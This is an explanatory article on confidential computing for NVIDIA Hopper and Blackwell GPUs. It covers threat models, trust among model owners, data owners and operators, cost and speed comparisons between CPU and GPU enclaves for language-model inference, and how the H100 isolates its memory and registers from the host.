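# Confidential computing on NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

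## What a confidential GPU is meant to protect

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it. The processor isolates part of the machine so that the machine's operators cannot read or alter what is inside. It also signs a report that a remote customer can check before sending anything secret. CPUs have offered this for about ten years. NVIDIA extended it to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation for running neural networks, with its Hopper generation. Early access began in July 2023 and general access in February 2024. The next generation, Blackwell, also supports it.

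Suppose a company has trained a language model that summarises medical records, and wants to sell hospitals access to it. The company has no data centre, so it rents a server with GPUs from an operator. A rival who obtained the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, would have the product. The hospitals' prompts contain patients' files. On an ordinary server, the operator can copy both the weights and the prompts. Even if the operator is honest, a bribed technician or an intruder with an administrator's password could do the same.

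Large companies now run services on this pattern. In June 2026 Apple announced that it was moving some Apple Intelligence work onto Google's cloud. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the servers combine Intel CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip, and Apple adds its own defences rather than relying on confidential computing alone. NVIDIA says the GPUs are Blackwell models. Three months later the Canadian AI company Cohere promised customers of its Model Vault service that neither the cloud provider nor Cohere could see their data.

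### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Disk encryption protects data at rest, and TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, protects data in transit. Neither protects data in use. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) points out that a prompt sits in memory as plaintext from the moment a model starts to process it.

The gap lasted so long because a processor needs the actual numbers in order to multiply them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security firm and an AI developer, makes the point for neural networks: running a model takes full access to its inputs, weights and outputs. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data that stays encrypted, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. It also leaves a second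 problem open. A typical homomorphic scheme hides the data but cannot by itself show that the machine ran the right program, as the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) notes. (The consortium is an industry body under the Linux Foundation, and chip makers are among its members.)

On a rented server, the plaintext is in memory that somebody else controls. Cloud operators divide a physical machine into virtual machines, each of which looks to its tenant like a whole computer. The hypervisor is the program that divides the machine, and on an ordinary server it can read all the memory it allocates. The host consists of the hypervisor, the physical machine's other software, and whoever controls them.

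Confidential computing restricts who can reach the plaintext without moving it. The hardware sets up a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, where code can run without the machine's owner being able to get in. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a TEE to prevent outsiders from viewing or changing the data inside it and from changing the code. The usual form today is the confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

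The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software in which a single flaw could undo the protection. For an ordinary cloud machine, it includes the hypervisor and the host's operating system. A confidential virtual machine removes those two, but the processor and its firmware remain, as does everything the tenant installs inside the virtual machine, from the operating system to the software libraries. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, warns that cloud providers often add their own software to the tenant's part, such as the firmware that boots the virtual machine, so the boundary between the two can be less clear than diagrams suggest.

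A remote customer cannot see any of this, and a host could start an ordinary virtual machine and call it confidential. Attestation guards against this by having the hardware sign a report of what it is and what firmware or software it started with. The customer, or a service acting for the customer, checks the report before releasing any secret. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), whose lead editor works at NVIDIA, states that a company that moves its work into confidential virtual machines but never checks their reports is not yet doing confidential computing.

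When data leaves the enclave to cross a network or reach another chip, ordinary encryption protects it. NVIDIA's GPUs use AES-GCM, a standard cipher that both hides data and reveals tampering. The sender encrypts the message with a 256-bit secret key and uses the same key to compute a short authentication tag over the result. The receiver, which holds the same key, recomputes the tag and rejects the message as altered if the two tags differ. Each message also needs its own 96-bit initialisation vector, a number that must never be used twice with the same key. Without it, identical messages would look identical when encrypted, and an eavesdropper could tell that something had repeated. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this number as a counter that each end keeps for itself. An attacker who records a valid message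 and resends it later therefore fails, because the receiver's counter has advanced and the old tag no longer matches.

### What a GPU does with a model

A GPU is close to being a separate computer, with thousands of small arithmetic units and its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the chip. To run a language model, a program on the CPU first copies the weights into HBM over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices, and the weights stay there. The CPU then sends data, such as the user's prompt, and submissions, which are instructions to start a piece of work. The GPU first reads the whole prompt, a phase called prefill. In the next phase, decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it reads the weights again for every token. The answer returns over PCIe. When a model is too big for one GPU, several GPUs share it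 and exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs.

The hospitals' text can be in CPU memory, on PCIe, in HBM and on NVLink, and a confidential virtual machine by itself covers only CPU memory. That is enough for most devices. A virtual machine can encrypt a file before sending it to a disk, for example, because the disk can store the file without decrypting it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, explains that a GPU has to compute on what it receives, so code and data must end up as plaintext in its memory. The enclave must therefore include the GPU, and the data needs protection on the way there.

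The GPU cannot provide this protection alone. Nertney and Mandakolathur say it needs a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and for AMD they recommend the SNP extension, which guards against memory tampering. This pairing may not remain the only approach. In October 2026, the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网) reported in *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* that NVIDIA had introduced "Confidential Bare Metal", an option for running sensitive models on dedicated physical servers in other companies' data centres.

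### NVIDIA's threat model

A threat model lists the attacks that a design should withstand and those it leaves to other defences. In the August 2025 version of the white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur start from three goals. The host must not be able to read the code and data in the virtual machine or alter them, and an attacker must not be able to read them by placing interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR, the connection to the CPU's main memory. An interposer is a small circuit placed between a chip and its socket or bus to watch or disturb the signals.

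The white paper lists most threats by name only. The explanations in this table follow the Confidential Computing Consortium's definitions where they exist.

| Threat | What the attacker does | NVIDIA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Software attack | Uses the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware to get at the enclave | In scope |
| Software rollback | Installs an older, genuine version that has a known flaw | In scope |
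| Data rollback and replay | Puts back an old copy of some data, or resends a recorded message | In scope |
| Cryptographic attack | Exploits a weakness in a cipher or algorithm | In scope |
| Basic physical attack | Monitors a bus, plugs a device into a port, or pulls out memory modules to read them | In scope |
| Sophisticated physical attack | Opens up or probes the chip itself, usually with long access to it | Out of scope |
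| Denial of service | Cuts the power or the network, or refuses to start the virtual machine | Out of scope |

Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who can control the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, watch and change PCIe traffic, load different firmware onto the GPU, reassign the GPU from one confidential virtual machine to another, or pull it out of its slot. The data should stay secret through all of this. They exclude attackers who open the chip package to probe its internal wiring or the HBM, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

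The threat model is least clear about physical attacks. The white paper's goals cover interposers, which the consortium counts as basic attacks because they are a form of bus monitoring, although installing one takes time alone with the server. But NVIDIA's guide to running proprietary models on customers' own servers, last updated on 1 June 2026, has a chapter called *Trust & Threat Model* that lists "physical attack" among the things the design does not protect against, without distinguishing basic attacks from sophisticated ones. One possible reason is that the guide covers the complete system, including the CPU, and CPU makers set their own limits. ANSSI states that hardware vendors put physical attacks out of scope, and mentions past cases in which hardware attacks exposed the secret keys behind attestation. It is safer to plan as if physical attacks are not covered, so locks, cameras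 and staff vetting at the data centre remain part of the protection. NVLink also needs a separate check, because Hopper's eight-GPU mode sends traffic between the GPUs unencrypted.

Side channels raise a similar difficulty. A side channel is an indirect clue, such as how long an operation takes or how much power it draws, that lets an attacker infer something about the data. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe measures against some of these. For example, the GPU switches off its performance counters in confidential mode because their readings could reveal what the chip is doing. The 2026 guide nonetheless excludes side channels as a class. The two statements are compatible, but a buyer who reads only the white paper could easily expect more protection than NVIDIA promises.

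A confidential GPU does not protect against denial of service, because encryption cannot stop whoever controls the power from shutting down the machine. The design aims only to ensure that an interruption reveals nothing. The host cannot access the keys, which last only until the virtual machine ends or the GPU resets.

### What each party gains, and whom it must still trust

Such a server involves three parties: the model owner, the data owner and the operator. Without confidential computing, either the model owner or the data owner has to expose something to the other. The model owner can protect the weights by keeping the model on its own systems and selling access over the internet, but it then receives the data owner's data. If it hands over the weights instead, the data can stay on the data owner's systems, but the data owner then has the weights. According to NVIDIA, confidential computing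 can protect both the weights and the data at once.

A confidential GPU lets a model owner put weights on a machine the owner does not control. The weights stay encrypted in transit and on disk, and a key-release service hands over the key only after checking the attestation. The owner must then trust whoever administers that service, and trust the program inside the enclave not to leak the weights through its normal outputs. For models whose theft would be dangerous, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available. RAND also requires the enclave to include protections against physical attack, a point on which NVIDIA's own documents differ.

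Confidential computing protects the data owner from the operator. It protects the data owner less from the model owner, who has usually written or chosen the program that handles the plaintext prompts inside the enclave. A program that logged every prompt would still pass attestation if everyone had approved it. NVIDIA's guide therefore treats malicious software images from the model owner, flaws in the code that runs the model, and logging by the application as out of scope. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that a data owner who cannot audit the code has to trust the model owner explicitly. They propose opening the source code to all parties and making the build reproducible, so that anyone can compile it and confirm that the result matches the program on the server. According to Kerner, Cohere says it will publish the software that serves its models for this reason.

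The operator benefits commercially because it can host work that customers would otherwise keep in-house, and can tell them that its own staff cannot see it. But it loses ordinary debugging and administration tools on the virtual machine, and it has to host software that it cannot inspect. Nertney and Mandakolathur respond to the concern that this software could endanger the host by saying that the GPU's protections need no special access to the hypervisor, and that the usual barriers between a virtual machine and its host stay in place. The other two parties still depend on the operator to keep the service running, launch it correctly and keep strangers away from the hardware. They may also depend on a fourth company, since NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* lists a separate supplier for the attestation and key-release software.

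Everyone in this arrangement has to trust the chip makers. ANSSI notes that the protection assumes that the manufacturer is honest, its signing keys have not leaked, and no government has coerced it. Outsiders have limited ways to check whether that trust is justified. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA had published some of the relevant software, including a driver and its attestation tools, but that most of the rest was closed and barely documented, so they inferred much of the design by watching how the parts communicate. ANSSI reported in October 2025 that none of the leading confidential CPU platforms had gone through a Common Criteria evaluation, the standard international scheme for certifying security products.

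ANSSI advises enabling confidential virtual machines wherever they are available, as an extra layer of protection, but not relying on them against a provider that might be hostile. It was writing about CPUs, but a confidential GPU depends on a confidential virtual machine and inherits its weaknesses. For the company with the medical model, the technology is therefore a sensible precaution against a careless operator or an employee who looks through memory with standard tools. If the company expects a determined attack by the operator itself, ANSSI would advise it to find another operator or use dedicated hardware in a building with controlled access.

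## Choosing between a CPU enclave and a GPU enclave

A confidential GPU must be used with a confidential virtual machine, so anyone who sets one up already has a CPU enclave. The first question is whether that enclave could run the model alone, which would remove the GPU, its firmware and its driver from the trusted computing base. This depends mostly on the size of the model, the number of simultaneous users and the length of their prompts.

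### The memory limit of early SGX

Much of the older advice against running neural networks in CPU enclaves goes back to Intel's first design, SGX, which appeared in its processors in 2015. SGX isolates a single application instead of a whole virtual machine. Its enclaves shared a reserved 128 MB region of memory, and bookkeeping left about 96 MB of that for applications, according to *Regaining Lost Seconds* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020). A program could be larger, but then the operating system had to move 4 KB pages in and out of the region as the program needed them.

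These moves were slow because the operating system is outside the enclave. When the program touches a missing page, the processor must first leave the enclave safely, which takes about 10,000 clock cycles. Loading and checking the page takes another 44,000, and re-entering the enclave takes 10,000 more. An ordinary page fault takes about 2,000 cycles in all. Liu and colleagues found that a simple program reading 1 GB of data in order ran about 46 times slower inside SGX than outside.

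A language model is close to the worst case for this design, because it reads all its weights for every token. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each has 14 GB of weights, or about 3.4 million pages. At 60,000 cycles per page and a clock speed of 3 GHz, paging alone would take more than a minute per token.

Intel later raised SGX's protected memory limit to gigabytes on server processors, but gave up hardware protection against replayed memory contents to do so. Confidential virtual machines under TDX and SEV-SNP can also use gigabytes of protected memory. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) lists computation as the main bottleneck for all three.

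### What still limits a newer CPU

*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Macquarie University, compared the speed of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one server's GPU, on its unprotected CPU, and on the same CPU under TDX. On average, the model ran 13 times slower than on the GPU when it used the unprotected CPU and 14 times slower under TDX, so almost all of the slowdown came from the CPU rather than the enclave.

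A CPU falls behind in two respects. It does fewer multiplications per second, which matters most in prefill. It also reads memory more slowly, which matters most in decode. For a single user, memory bandwidth sets a ceiling on decode speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters occupy 140 GB at 16 bits each, or 70 GB at 8 bits. *Confidential LLM Inference*, a 2025 ETH Zurich study by Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, used Intel Xeon processors with eight memory channels, each running at 4,800 million transfers per second. At 8 bytes per transfer, each processor has a memory bandwidth of 307 GB/s. Intel's newer Xeon 6900P series has twelve channels at up to 8,800 million transfers per second, or 845 GB/s. NVIDIA specifies 3,350 GB/s for the SXM version of the H100, its main Hopper GPU.

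| Processor | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling with 8-bit weights | Ceiling with 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Xeon, as in the ETH Zurich study | 307 GB/s | 4.4 tokens/s | 2.2 tokens/s |
| One Xeon 6900P | 845 GB/s | 12 tokens/s | 6 tokens/s |
| One H100 SXM | 3,350 GB/s | 48 tokens/s | Weights do not fit in 80 GB |

Real speeds are lower, since no program uses the full bandwidth and the model reads other data besides its weights. Chrapek and colleagues use 200 milliseconds per token, roughly the time a person takes to read a word, as the standard for acceptable service. The 70-billion-parameter model missed it even on two Xeon processors. Together they offer 614 GB/s of bandwidth, so at 16 bits each token takes at least 228 milliseconds, even with the enclave switched off.

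Batching, or processing several users' requests together, can raise total speed because one reading of the weights serves the whole batch. With 16 users and 8-bit weights, the older Xeon's ceiling rises from 4.4 to 70 tokens per second in total, although each user still gets at most 4.4. The H100's ceiling rises by the same factor. Larger batches keep raising the ceiling until arithmetic becomes the limit, because each token on this model takes about 140 billion additions and multiplications however many users share the weights. On a 60-core Xeon running the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Chrapek and colleagues found that total speed stopped rising at a batch of 64 with 8-bit weights and at around 512 with 16-bit weights.

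Batching therefore improves the GPU's cost-effectiveness more than its speed relative to the CPU. A GPU that serves one person leaves most of its arithmetic units idle, but its owner still pays for them. Batching has a limit on the GPU too, because each conversation needs its own key-value cache of intermediate results. The 8-bit weights leave only about 10 GB of an H100's 80 GB for these caches, whereas a server CPU can have hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

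During prefill, the model applies each weight to many tokens at once, so a long prompt resembles a large batch. CPUs are slow at this. The medical company would use its model to turn long records into short summaries, so prefill would be much of the computation.

### Slalom: borrowing an untrusted GPU

Before confidential GPUs existed, researchers looked for ways to use an ordinary GPU without exposing the data to it. The best-known scheme is *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018). Most of the computation in a neural network is linear: a layer multiplies its input *x* by a fixed matrix of weights *W*. Slalom therefore sends the multiplications to a GPU in the same server and keeps the nonlinear steps in the enclave. In VGG16, an image-recognition network, the nonlinear steps took about 1.5% of the computation on a single CPU thread.

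The enclave hides each input by adding random numbers to it, which is called blinding. Before any user data arrives, the enclave picks a random vector *r* and computes *rW*. When an input *x* arrives, it sends *x + r* to the GPU. The GPU returns (*x + r*)*W*, which equals *xW + rW*, and the enclave subtracts the stored *rW* to get *xW*.

These calculations use modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a fixed prime. Suppose the prime is 17, the secret input is 5, the weight is 3 and the random number is 14. The enclave sends 5 + 14 = 19, which wraps around to 2. The GPU multiplies by 3 and returns 6. The enclave then subtracts the stored correction, 14 × 3 = 42, which wraps around to 8. The result, 6 − 8 = −2, wraps around to 15, the correct product of 5 and 3. Since the random number could have been anything from 0 to 16, the GPU's owner can't learn anything about the 5 from the 2.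 Slalom uses a prime just under 17 million and first rounds the network's inputs and weights to whole numbers. It can use each mask only once, because anyone who saw two inputs under the same mask could subtract one from the other and learn how they differ.

Blinding does not stop a dishonest operator from returning a wrong product, so Slalom checks products with a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. When the GPU returns a matrix *C* as the product of two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B*, the enclave picks a random vector *s* and compares *Cs* with *A*(*Bs*). That takes 3*n*² multiplications, whereas computing the product in the usual way takes *n*³, or about 1,400 times as many when *n* = 4,096. If the enclave draws each entry of *s* from *k* possible values, a wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1/*k*. Tramèr and Boneh use about a million values and run the check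 twice, so a wrong result from a 50-layer network would pass less than once in 22 billion attempts.

The weights stay fixed while a model is in use, so the enclave can also compute *Ws* in advance and keep it secret. It can then check a product with one multiplication for each number in the input and output, and no longer needs to hold the weights. This cut VGG16's memory needs from 550 MB to 36 MB, well within the old SGX limit. On a desktop with SGX, VGG16 ran 10.7 times faster with blinding and checking than entirely inside the enclave.

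That speed-up excludes preparation time. *Slalom at the Carnival*, by Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues, points out that computing the corrections requires running every linear layer on the masks inside the slow enclave. Preparing and using the corrections takes longer in total than running the whole network in the enclave. The scheme helps only if the server has quiet periods to prepare masks in advance, and a busy server runs out of them. Slalom's prototype avoided the problem by computing the corrections outside the enclave, which is insecure according to its own code comments.

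Training is harder still because the weights change after every batch, so each stored *rW* becomes useless almost at once. The weights also vary more in size during training, which makes the rounding harder. Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem. Slalom also doesn't hide the weights from the GPU, so it would not suit the medical company on a rented server even for inference, because the operator could copy the model.

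### Why splitting fails for language models

Slalom's blinding cannot handle attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others, because both matrices in the multiplication come from the user's prompt. Neither matrix is available in advance, so the enclave cannot prepare a correction. The enclave could do the multiplication itself, but *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) notes that the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) offers a way to check attention on an untrusted GPU, but leaves combining this check with secrecy to future research.

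The masks also take up a lot of space. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, two of the matrices in each layer each take 3,072 numbers as input and produce 8,192. One mask and its two corrections contain 19,456 numbers, or about 78 KB at four bytes each. Over 28 layers, that is 2.2 MB per token, so an 800-token answer would use up 1.7 GB of prepared masks and corrections for these matrices alone.

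Batan Arachchige and colleagues adapted Slalom's blinding to this model under TDX. None of 100 answers exactly matched the original model's, and only 20% of the tokens agreed, because rounding the weights and inputs changed the results. The meaning mostly survived, with an average similarity score of 93%. Their own scheme avoids the rounding by adding ordinary random noise, but it assumes that the GPU returns correct results, and it was still 8.4 times slower than the unprotected GPU. Even with no masking, splitting the work between TDX and the GPU was only about twice as fast as TDX alone, so a better mask could not have gained much on that machine.

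Reusing masks would save time and storage, and several systems that protect model weights on customers' devices do this in part by preparing a handful of secret vectors and mixing them in new proportions for each request. Saini and colleagues found that fresh masks were 37 to 55 times slower on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, where the first token took 187 seconds instead of 3.6. They also showed that reused masks can be removed. Any mix of ten vectors stays within the same ten-dimensional space, so an attacker who collects slightly more than ten samples can work out that space and filter out the masks. Recovering one layer's secrets took about six minutes. Another scheme, ArrowCloak, disguises the weights differently, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack on it too.

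This leaves two serious options for a large language model. One is to bring the GPU inside the enclave. NVIDIA has done this, and *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) describes research designs that propose other ways to do it. The other option is to make the CPU fast enough to do all the work.

### Running Llama 2 entirely on the CPU

Chrapek and colleagues tested the CPU option with Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On two servers, each with two Intel Xeon processors, they compared SGX and TDX with the bare machine and an ordinary virtual machine. The processors have Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), circuits that multiply small blocks of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Intel's extension for PyTorch, which uses AMX, ran about twice as fast as the common Hugging Face library.

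On a single processor, SGX reduced performance by 4.8 to 6.2% and TDX reduced it by 5.5 to 10.7%. Part of TDX's overhead came from virtualisation, which reduced performance by 1.8 to 5.4% even without security features. Five other models of 6 to 8 billion parameters lost between 3.1 and 13.1%. Retrieval systems, which search a document store for material relevant to a question, lost 6 to 7% when the whole search process ran under TDX.

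AMX gave only a 1 to 4% advantage for small batches of 16-bit numbers, as expected if memory bandwidth is the limit. For large batches, the advantage grew to several hundred percent. Anyone renting a CPU enclave for this purpose should check that the virtual machine can use AMX, particularly with 8-bit weights. Without it, the 8-bit software responded up to 18 times more slowly because it had no other efficient way to do the arithmetic.

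Overhead was much higher when a model ran across both processors in a server, at 12 to 24% for TDX and up to 230% for SGX. Each processor has its own memory, and a program runs well only if its data is in the memory next to the processor using it. TDX did not apply the team's settings for where to put the data, and SGX presented all the memory as a single pool. The hardware also encrypts everything that passes between the two processors. A related setting, which divides one processor's memory into zones, raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%. It is therefore best to keep the model on one processor and leave that setting off.

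### Cost and security compared with an H100

Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of running the 7-billion-parameter model under TDX with the cost of running it on a confidential H100 rented from Microsoft's cloud. They priced the CPU at Google's spot rates, the discounted rates for machines that the provider can take back at short notice. With prompts and answers of 128 tokens each, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token for small batches. The difference shrank as the batch grew, and at 128 requests the costs were equal. Longer prompts closed the gap faster. At a batch size of four, one doubling of the prompt length turned the CPU's 86% cost advantage into a 10% disadvantage.

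The comparison covers only one small model, and rental prices change. Intel helped fund the work and supplied hardware. On the other hand, the study put the H100's loss from confidential mode at 4 to 8%, whereas *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured 17.7% and 21.1% on two other models. If the GPU lost 20% instead of 6%, each of its tokens would cost nearly a fifth more, and the CPU would stay competitive up to somewhat larger batches. The general pattern seems sound either way, because it comes from paying for a GPU that is mostly idle.

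Chrapek and colleagues also argue that CPU enclaves are safer because they are more mature and encrypt both main memory and the traffic between processors, while the H100 does not encrypt its HBM or its NVLink traffic. The lack of NVLink encryption is a strong argument against the H100 for models that need several GPUs. The lack of HBM encryption is a weaker one, because HBM is inside the GPU's package and much harder to reach than removable memory modules. A simpler argument for the CPU is that using a GPU adds the GPU's flaws to those of the CPU enclave.

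SGX requires the owner to trust less software than TDX does, because an SGX enclave can hold just one application and a small support library. TDX includes a whole operating system, and the user has to set up disk encryption separately. But the ETH Zurich team found TDX considerably easier to use for complex programs. Most model-serving software will run on TDX with little change.

### A rule for choosing

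The first step is to estimate the CPU's token rate by dividing its memory bandwidth by the bytes of weights the model reads per token, then halving the result to allow for everything the formula leaves out. If the estimate is at least five tokens per second, a CPU enclave can generate text as fast as a person reads. The older Xeon can do this with up to about 30 GB of weights, or 15 billion parameters at 16 bits, and the Xeon 6900P with up to about 85 GB, or about 40 billion parameters.

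A CPU enclave is the better choice if the model passes that test, prompts are short, and the server rarely handles more than a few dozen requests at once. It also suits document search and other work with small models. A confidential GPU is better for training, larger models, long prompts, or a service busy enough to keep the GPU occupied. When the choice is close, it makes sense to rent both for a day and measure them with real prompts, because doubling the prompt length reversed the result in the ETH Zurich study. The medical company will probably need the GPU because it has long records and serves many hospitals.

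## How the GPU is closed to its host

On an ordinary server, the host has two ways into a GPU. The first is PCIe, over which the GPU presents its control registers and parts of its memory as ranges of addresses that the CPU can read and write almost like its own memory. Engineers call these ranges BARs, after the base address registers that set their position. The second is the driver, the program that decides which parts of GPU memory belong to which job. An operator who wanted the medical company's weights could read them through a BAR, or have the driver assign the memory that holds them to their own program. Closing these routes requires changing the GPU, the CPU or the software, and researchers had tried all three before NVIDIA sold a confidential GPU.

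### Research designs before Hopper

In *Graviton*, Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018) proposed changing the GPU's command processor, which fetches instructions from the CPU and passes them to the rest of the chip. Under Graviton, the driver still chooses where to put things in memory, but it can no longer edit the tables that determine which program may use which page. It must send requests to the command processor, which records the owner of every 4 KB page in a part of GPU memory that nothing else can reach. The command processor rejects any request to give one customer's page to another, and wipes each page before anyone else can use it. It normally releases a page only on a request authenticated with the owner's key. If the customer's program has crashed, the driver can reclaim the memory without that key, but the command processor still wipes it first, so an attacker who abuses this can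 interrupt the work but not read it. For a GPU with 6 GB of memory, the ownership records occupy 12 MB.

Only a GPU manufacturer could build what Graviton needs, so Graviton ran its software on NVIDIA Titan cards and emulated the missing hardware. Machine-learning programs ran 17 to 33% slower, mainly because of encryption. Emulation gives a rough idea of speed but cannot show that a real chip would enforce the rules.

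Jang, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs*, changed the path to the GPU rather than the GPU itself. Their design, HIX, moves the critical part of the driver into an SGX enclave and gives the enclave sole use of the GPU's memory-mapped windows. It also locks the routing of PCIe traffic once the enclave has started, so that the operating system cannot divert it. The same method could protect other kinds of accelerator. It does not defend against physical attacks that inject traffic into the PCIe bus with special hardware or access the GPU's memory directly. HIX also needs new CPU instructions and changes to the PCIe hardware, which the researchers had to emulate. They measured an average slowdown of 26%.

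Both teams excluded side channels. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) criticised the early GPU enclaves for this and demonstrated a side-channel attack.

Other researchers tried to avoid new hardware because, as Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out, hardware changes take a long time to reach working data centres. Their system, Honeycomb, analyses each GPU program when it loads and checks that it is safe to run, so its protection depends on the analysis being correct for every program. According to Gu and colleagues (2023), SAGE uses an SGX enclave on the same machine to check the GPU and establish that it can be trusted. The enclave does this from outside the chip, without support from the GPU's hardware. Neither system adds a physical barrier between the host and the GPU's memory.

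### From film protection to the H100

NVIDIA could change its own chips, which already had a feature it could build on. To prevent copying of protected films, its GPUs keep the decoded frames in a "video protected region" of memory. A secure display engine can read the frames and send them to the screen. Any other engine that reads from the region gets an error if it then tries to write outside it. When confidential computing appeared, a few NVIDIA engineers wondered whether a similar rule could protect computation.

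The Ampere generation, which preceded Hopper, had enough of the hardware for a partial version of confidential computing. With new firmware, the GPU could set up a memory region from which only SEC2, a small security processor inside the chip, could carry data out, and SEC2 encrypted the data first. This kept the data secret but not the program code, and an attacker could still alter either one because the GPU restricted what left the region but not what entered it. NVIDIA called the feature Ampere Protected Memory so that customers would not mistake it for full confidential computing.

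Microsoft offered it as a limited preview on its Azure cloud in 2022. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) compared the preview with the H100 in *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft. The preview used a virtual machine with Trusted Launch, which checks the software the machine boots but does not encrypt its memory against the host. The preview's GPU could attest to only part of its state. For the H100, Microsoft switched to confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with SEV-SNP.

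Late in the H100's development, NVIDIA's confidential computing team asked for the hardware features it needed, and the chip's designers found ways to fit them in. Gu and colleagues observe that the system adds new protection on top of older components so that existing programs keep working. They think this makes the system more complex, enlarges its attack surface and makes its security harder to assess.

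### The compute protected region

In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside most of its memory as the compute protected region. The small remainder stays open and holds encrypted commands and data on their way in or out. Inside the region, the weights and prompts are plaintext, so the arithmetic units can work on them directly. A hardware PCIe firewall blocks the CPU from the region and from most of the GPU's control registers, and a hardware NVLink firewall blocks other GPUs from the region.

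The firewalls block access from outside, but the GPU must also prevent its own engines from leaking data. Normally, a program on the arithmetic units can read a secret from one part of memory and write it to another part that the host can see. Gu and colleagues explain that in confidential mode, an engine that has accessed the protected region can no longer access memory outside it, and any attempt causes a memory fault.

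The copy engines, the units that move data to and from GPU memory, encrypt data in hardware as it leaves the region. When they bring data in, they decrypt it and check that nobody has altered it. Ampere lacked this check. If the host changes a few of the encrypted weights or swaps in a different program, the check fails.

Suppose a bug in the medical company's software gives the GPU the wrong address for a finished summary, and that address is in open memory. An ordinary GPU would write the summary there in plaintext, where the host could read it. A confidential H100 would stop with a fault. But the hardware cannot check whether a transfer is legitimate, so the hospitals still have to trust the software inside the enclave.

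Gu and colleagues found one exception to the encryption rule. SEC2 on the H100 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so the signals it sends to the driver when it finishes a task travel in plaintext. These signals do not contain the customer's data, but the host can read or forge them.

### What the host can still read

The host needs some control over the GPU, at least to reset it, so the PCIe firewall cannot block every register. NVIDIA's BAR0 decoupler, named after the window through which the CPU reaches the registers, leaves a limited set available for managing the GPU and hides the rest.

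NVIDIA does not publish a full list of the registers or their functions. Gu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and read the entire 16 MB window of an H100, four bytes at a time. They ran this scan of about 4.2 million reads first with confidential mode off, then with it on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
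| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. This is good evidence that the decoupler works and covers nearly everything, but much weaker evidence that the remaining fields are harmless, because nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of them contain. A zero may come from a hidden register or an unused address, and this ambiguity makes the GPU harder to attack but also harder to audit. The program only read the registers, so the scan does not show which of them a host could change, and it covered only one GPU model.

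Gu and colleagues found one thing the host can learn through this window, which is that a program on the GPU has made a memory error. The GPU logs the error in an encrypted buffer and moves a pointer to the next free slot. The host can see the pointer move but can't tell what the error was. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because such errors are rare, but they want NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them.

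### Debugging ports and developer mode

Engineers have other ways to look inside a GPU. One is JTAG, a standard port for debugging chips, which confidential mode disables. Another is the baseboard management controller, a separate computer on the server's motherboard that technicians use to manage the machine remotely and that normally has deep access to everything in the server. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block any path from this controller to a customer's data and let it read only basic information about the card's health.

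Confidential mode also switches off the performance counters. Developers use profiling tools such as Nsight Systems to find out why a program is slow, and NVIDIA warns in its operations guide that the firewalls block these tools. The GPU therefore has a third setting besides off and on, called "devtools", which turns the counters back on for testing.

NVIDIA has described devtools in two ways. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud stated in 2023 that it turns the protections off, although the driver handles data the same way as in confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur's 2025 white paper states that encryption stays on and only the counters become available. Either way, devtools is unsuitable for real secrets.

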